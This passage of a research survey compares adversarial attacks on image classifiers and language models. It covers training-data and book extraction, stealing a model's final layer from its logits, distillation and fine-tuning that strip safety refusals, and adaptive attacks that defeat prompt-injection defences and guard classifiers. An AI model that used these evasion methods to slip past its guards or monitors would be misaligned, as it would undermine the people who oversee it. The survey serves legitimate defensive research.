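The search need not produce a training picture, since adversarial examples show that an image can get a high probability for "panda" without looking like a panda. The search might reveal something private if each label stands for one person and the result resembles that person's face. But if a label covers thousands of different pictures, even a realistic result need not match any of them.

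A language model produces the same kind of data it was trained on, so if it has memorised a document, an attacker can enter the beginning and let the model continue. If the model gives each of the document's next 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, it reproduces all 50 about 36% of the time, because $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. At 0.5 per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is:

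$$n = \frac{\log(0.1)}{\log(1-q)}$$

Hayes and colleagues used this measure to check whether the texts most vulnerable to membership inference were also easy to extract. Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Even the most extractable of those 713 had only about a one in 100,000 chance of being extracted on each attempt, so an attacker would need around 230,000 attempts. Training can therefore leave a detectable trace of a text without making the text easy to extract.

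Extraction does work on some texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models with books that its authors suspected were in the training data. They chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised large parts of them. In a few cases, they recovered entire books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted only long blocks of nearly identical text, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. Extraction like this is much better evidence that a text was in the training data than a slightly low loss.

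These results don't conflict with the near-chance results for membership inference, because the two concern different texts. Duan et al. and Hayes et al. measured membership inference on average documents, most of which a model trains on about once. The internet may contain many copies and quotations of a popular book, so a model can train on the same passages many times in a single pass over its training data. A low average risk therefore doesn't mean that the most exposed documents are safe.

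Safety training may also hide memorised text without removing it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites a study from the same year, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuning activates verbatim recall of copyrighted books. If only refusal prevents a model from reciting a book, anything that weakens the refusal could expose the text. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent vulnerability because it cannot write out a training example.

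### Recovering weights from outputs

The model itself is a third kind of secret. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks by sending a moderate number of queries to online prediction services.

The linear case shows how little an attacker may need. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and computes the log-odds of "spam" as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. The attacker sends three queries and converts the probabilities into log-odds:

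- The input (0, 0) gives a probability of 62%, or log-odds of 0.5, so $b = 0.5$.
- The input (1, 0) gives 92%, or log-odds of 2.5, so $w_1 = 2$.
- The input (0, 1) gives 38%, or log-odds of −0.5, so $w_2 = -1$.

The attacker now has the whole model, and $n + 1$ well-chosen queries are enough to recover it if it has $n$ inputs. This method doesn't work directly on a deep network, whose outputs depend on its weights in a much more complicated way.

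But the final step of a language model is linear. For each token, the last hidden layer produces a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the network's width. The model multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

Consider a tiny model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

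If one prompt produces $h = (1, 2)$, the scores are (1, 2, 3, −1). A second prompt with $h = (3, 1)$ gives (3, 1, 4, 2). A third with $h = (5, 5)$ gives (5, 5, 10, 0), which is twice the first list of scores plus the second. Any further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, because $h$ contains only two numbers. Without seeing $h$ or $W$, the attacker can observe that every list of four scores is a combination of the same two and conclude that the width is two.

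In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of attack to commercial models using customer access. They found that OpenAI's older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the entire final matrix of both for less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5-Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

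The attack relied on the service's log-probabilities, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). These differ from the scores by a number that is the same for every token, so an attacker can cancel it by subtracting one token's value from all the others. Some ambiguity remains, because for any invertible matrix $A$:

$$Wh = (WA)(A^{-1}h)$$

The matrices $W$ and $WA$ can produce the same outputs, so the attacker can recover the final layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix $A$. The earlier layers also remain secret.

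This attack works on language models because they have far more possible tokens than dimensions, as Llama 3 8B does. A CIFAR-10 classifier might compute ten scores from 512 numbers. Its outputs could then have at most ten independent directions, which would not reveal that the width is 512. The attack would also work on a classifier with more labels than dimensions, so language models are vulnerable to it because of their vocabulary size rather than anything specific to language.

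### Copying what the model does

Most people who want a copy of a language model don't need its exact weights. They can send it many prompts, collect the replies and train their own model on them, a process called distillation or imitation. *DistillGuard* (2026) says this is arguably a more practical threat than recovering weights, because the attacker doesn't need to know the original model's design and can use ordinary fine-tuning tools.

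Researchers did the same with classifiers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a distinction from 2020 between accurate copies, which give the original's answers on natural inputs, and faithful copies, which do so even on adversarial inputs. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a cheap substitute, but using the copy to develop attacks on the original requires fidelity, at least around the inputs that matter.

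Accuracy is harder to define for a language model, because a copy can sound like the original without having its factual knowledge. *From Models to Services* cites research in which imitation mostly passed on style and rarely passed on factual knowledge or abilities, which would reduce the threat to the most advanced models. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) instead cites work showing that pairs of prompts and replies are enough to clone capable models.

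Both could be right, because results depend on the student model and its training data. A few thousand general conversations can teach a weak model to sound confident, but can't contain most of what a large model knows. A student that is already capable may benefit much more from many worked solutions to the kinds of problem it will face. A classifier has a narrower task, so an attacker can cover more of its behaviour with the same number of queries.

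Copying a language model can also remove its safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* used only harmless prompts to copy a medical language model into a model with a different design, and the copy lost much of the original's safety behaviour. Imitation itself may not be the cause, because Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless replies in a point-by-point style made it answer most harmful requests. Either way, an attacker can end up with a model that gives medical answers without the original's refusals, a risk that doesn't arise when copying a digit classifier because it has no safeguards to lose.

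## Do the same defences work, and fail, for both?

Researchers have tried adversarial training, mathematical guarantees and attack detectors on both image classifiers and language models. In both cases, these defences work best against attacks that the defender can describe in advance, and many published ones failed once attackers adapted to them. Language models can also use two defences that an ordinary image classifier lacks: a second model that reads their replies, and extra reasoning before they answer.

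### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+d),\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the usual attack on each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) say in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that developers commonly use a ten-step attack for the inner part, so each training step takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

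In 2017, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) classifies 75.28% correctly with the same budget of 8/255, under AutoAttack, a tougher standard test that combines four attacks. It gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared 41 robust models with ordinary versions of the same designs. The robust versions were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

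More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

In a small study, roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their original labels, so people scored only about 90% against those labels. Even the standard limit on how much an image can be altered therefore sometimes allows an alteration that changes the correct answer.

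### Adversarial training on text

The same formula applies to language models, but the inner search is much harder. GCG tests 256,000 suffixes to build one attack, so running it on every training example would take an enormous amount of compute. Many developers instead train on attacks prepared in advance.

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that rely on such examples. Meta-SecAlign had limited the success rate of prompt injection to 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an attack that adapted to it succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded in every test of StruQ, another defence against injection, and of Circuit Breakers, which trains on a model's internal activations to prevent jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks failed in the same way. Adversarial training made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when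 it kept searching for attacks as the model trained, and only against the kinds of change it searched.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, kept searching for new adversarial examples during training. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, where every input has a correct label. In each round, they used GCG to attack the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and to below 5% after further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers.

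This robustness carried over to a weaker attack that also added text at the end of the input. Larger models kept most of their protection when GCG inserted its text near the end instead, but no model size reliably resisted text inserted at the beginning. A defender who knew where an attacker would add text could train against that attack, but someone who rewrites a request as a role-play can change the entire request.

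Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search through text by perturbing the model's internal activations, which an optimiser can change smoothly. Howe and colleagues think this would use computing power more efficiently than GCG and might help defenders keep up with attackers. However, a limit on how far the activations can move does not correspond to a known set of prompts. It may allow activations that no text could produce, while a rewritten request may move the activations beyond it.

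### What a guarantee covers

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may find changes that the training missed. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy and returning the most common label.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies receive the label "panda", and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $\|d\|_2$, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, the fraction cannot fall below:

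$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|d\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The fraction falls gradually because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap. It stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as the distance is less than the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and $R$ is 0.58. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number can change by up to 0.58/√3,072, which is about 0.0105, or 2.7/255. This is about a third of the usual budget. The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

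No attack within this radius can change the label. But increasing $\sigma$ to enlarge the radius also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

Gaussian noise does not work directly on words, but a text classifier can vote on random samples of them instead. Suppose a message has 100 tokens and each sample keeps ten of them at their original positions, with the rest hidden. If an attacker replaces three tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of the replacements is:

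$$\frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdot\frac{88}{98} \approx 0.73$$

Only 27% of the samples can change label. If 80% were originally classified as "harmful", at least 53% still are, so the message keeps its label. With seven replacements, more than half of the samples contain an altered token, so the method can no longer guarantee the label. Other text versions use random synonyms or deletions, and certify labels against a limited number of substitutions or added words.

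These guarantees are measured in changes to the text, which are a poor guide to changes in meaning. One substitution can reverse the correct label, and a paraphrase may change every word but keep the meaning. If a classifier wrongly labels a harmful request as safe, smoothing can also certify that nearby requests get the same wrong label. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, note that smoothing, like adversarial training, requires the defender to know which changes an attacker can make.

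### Guards are classifiers too

Many developers use a separate guard model to check a language model's inputs, outputs, or both. The guard labels each message as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Because the guard is a classifier, an attacker can evade it with the same methods that work against a spam filter.

Nasr and colleagues tested four guards designed to catch attacks in prompts. Three were versions of BERT trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks, and the fourth was Google's proprietary Model Armor. Their search program received each guard's verdict and confidence score and used them to adjust its attacks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the guards and 71% of the time against the other, PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so blocking them would also have blocked legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still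 consider guards useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic has built a stronger system for a narrower task, blocking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one guard that checked prompts and another that checked replies as the model wrote them. Developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and used it to generate training examples for both guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real queries.

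Testers later found ways to hide harmful content from guards that checked only the prompt or only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a guard that checks both together, then reduced the computation the system needed in two stages. The table compares these systems with a later implementation of the original design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

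| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap guard, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a guard for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

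The linear probe in the last system reads the protected model's activations, like the probes used to study refusal. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so a single odd word does not block a whole reply. In tests on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second guard, and the system then combined the two scores. The mistakes of a probe and a separate guard were less alike than those of two separate guards, which helps explain why this combination worked well.

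The evidence that the last system is cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as easy to break as the first system, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models and were tested with different questions and rewards.

All of the systems can be broken. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, meaning jailbreaks that work on most questions in a subject. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

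A guard that reads a language model's replies has an advantage that an image classifier's detector lacks. To get past it, an attacker usually has to make the model disguise its answer, which can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a test of difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that disguised both the questions and the answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who wants an image classifier to misread a stop sign doesn't have this problem, because the attack only has to produce a wrong label.

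### When defenders test their own defences

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly broke published defences for image classifiers using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial images. Nasr and colleagues say that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences presented at leading conferences.

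Some of these defences made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The defence looks strong, but the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore that step when calculating the gradient, then test the resulting image on the complete system. The main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers now excludes defences that only block gradients in this way.

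In "The Attacker Moves Second", Nasr and colleagues did much the same to 12 language-model defences in October 2025, using the automated and human attackers described earlier. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and could adapt to each defence. They generally kept the tests from each defence's original paper and added a few others. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the main results of the automated attacks.

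| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra text in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Guard models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Guard models | PIGuard | 71% |
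| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The last two defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as suspicious if the model fails. MELON runs an assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection. The attack on MELON worked most of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the check, and full knowledge of it raised the success rate by 19 percentage points.

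The tests differed, so these percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. PIGuard's 71%, for instance, does not show that it is safer than MELON. The results do show, however, that the original tests were too weak.

A good score also means less for a language model than for an image classifier. Anyone can test a new image defence with AutoAttack, but no automated attack on language models is as reliable. On a selected group of tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time.

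### Are larger models more robust?

Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack unless their developers also train them to resist attacks. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion weights made the model easier to attack, and size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

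Larger safety-trained chat models from the Qwen2.5 family refused harmful requests more reliably than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that safety training was responsible, because larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

They also compared how much computing power each side needs. When the defender doubles the amount of adversarial training, the attacker needs more compute to reach a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's compute by $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker only 128 times as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, so the attacker's advantage might eventually reverse, but it has not at the sizes tested.

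As with language models, scale seems to make adversarial training more effective for image classifiers without replacing it. Zaremba and colleagues describe a large adversarial-training project that used about five billion training examples. It raised the best accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by more than ten percentage points, to 71% with an attack budget of 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that bigger models and more data help, but with the limits described above.

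Greater general ability does not guarantee protection either. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that differences in capability explain only about 10% of the variation in how well leading models resist jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvements in safety to engineering work rather than greater intelligence.

### Does thinking for longer help?

Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computing power two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used to reason, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring text inside marked tags, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened when the researchers put hostile instructions into web pages that a model had to read.

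Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make it break a content rule at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers retried successful attacks at other settings, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

More reasoning did not help when the rule was ambiguous. An automated attacker could often remove the obvious bad intent from a harmful question and ask for related information that the rules permitted. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success mainly to a mismatch between the test's definition of harm and the model's rules. A model that follows its rules perfectly can still give information that someone else considers harmful.

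In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in smaller open models. When QwQ-32B was told not to follow instructions in the data, increasing its reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens raised its resistance to prompt injection from about 35% to 75%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit.

Long reasoning can also create a risk if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something forbidden, such as a secret password. The probability of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is:

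$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^L$$

This is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the share of one model's reasoning that stayed free of injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Such a failure may do little harm if the final answer is correct, but it matters when the reasoning contains a secret or can trigger tools.

An ordinary image classifier has no comparable defence, because it performs a fixed calculation on each image and cannot check its answer against a written rule. Randomised smoothing also uses extra computing power when the classifier runs, but only to classify noisy copies of the same image.

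Zaremba and colleagues found that a version of o1 with image input classified altered photographs more accurately when it reasoned for longer. But other researchers had altered the photographs to fool Google's Bard, not o1. A fixed set of altered images is a weak test for the same reason that a fixed list of jailbreaks is, so this result doesn't show that reasoning would protect o1 from an attacker with access to its gradients.

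Reasoning and adversarial training may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust. It suggests that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, adversarial training could make an attacked input familiar enough for the model to apply its rules.

### Harder to break, but still breakable

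Recent language models are harder to attack than earlier ones. According to Davies, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. The UK AI Security Institute, where he works, still broke every system it tested. Its testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals. The models resisted most attacks and stopped almost all of those that only disguised the request in a fixed way. Most of the attacks that still succeeded adjusted to the model's replies. Developers therefore seem to have made more progress against known tricks than against attackers who can keep trying.

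Prompt injection is also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The lower figure at 100 attempts suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others, a difference that an average rate hides.

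Anthropic's later model, Opus 5, did much better on different tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, and a new kind of attack might do better. In a general injection test by Gray Swan, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

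These gains are hard to compare with the slower progress on CIFAR-10. An image classifier's robust accuracy measures its performance against an attacker with full access to its weights. Most tests of commercial language models measure how often, or how quickly, an attacker without that access succeeds. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise. An image classifier might also look more robust if its developer kept the weights secret and blocked suspicious users.

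### Two readings of the same failures

Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections "the exact same" adversarial problems that researchers have studied for a decade. Some evidence supports this view. Image classifiers and language models both learned to resist the attacks in their training data but then failed against new ones. In both fields, attackers could also fool a model and its detector at the same time. We would expect both kinds of model to fail in these ways if they learn unreliable boundaries from limited data.

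But the failures could also come from weak testing. Almost any defence looks strong if researchers test it only against old attacks, whatever the cause of the underlying vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues also list broken defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference, and methods that failed to make models forget information. These problems have different causes, so a history of broken defences cannot by itself show that jailbreaks and adversarial images share a cause. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language model's defences has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial images.

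The defences that work are more informative. Adversarial training that kept searching for new attacks protected both image classifiers and the text classifiers Howe and colleagues studied against the kinds of change covered in training. This is some evidence of a shared weakness, at least when a language model is used as a classifier. Extra reasoning and limits outside the model, such as CaMeL's fixed programs, also protect language models, but they would not make an ordinary image classifier more accurate.
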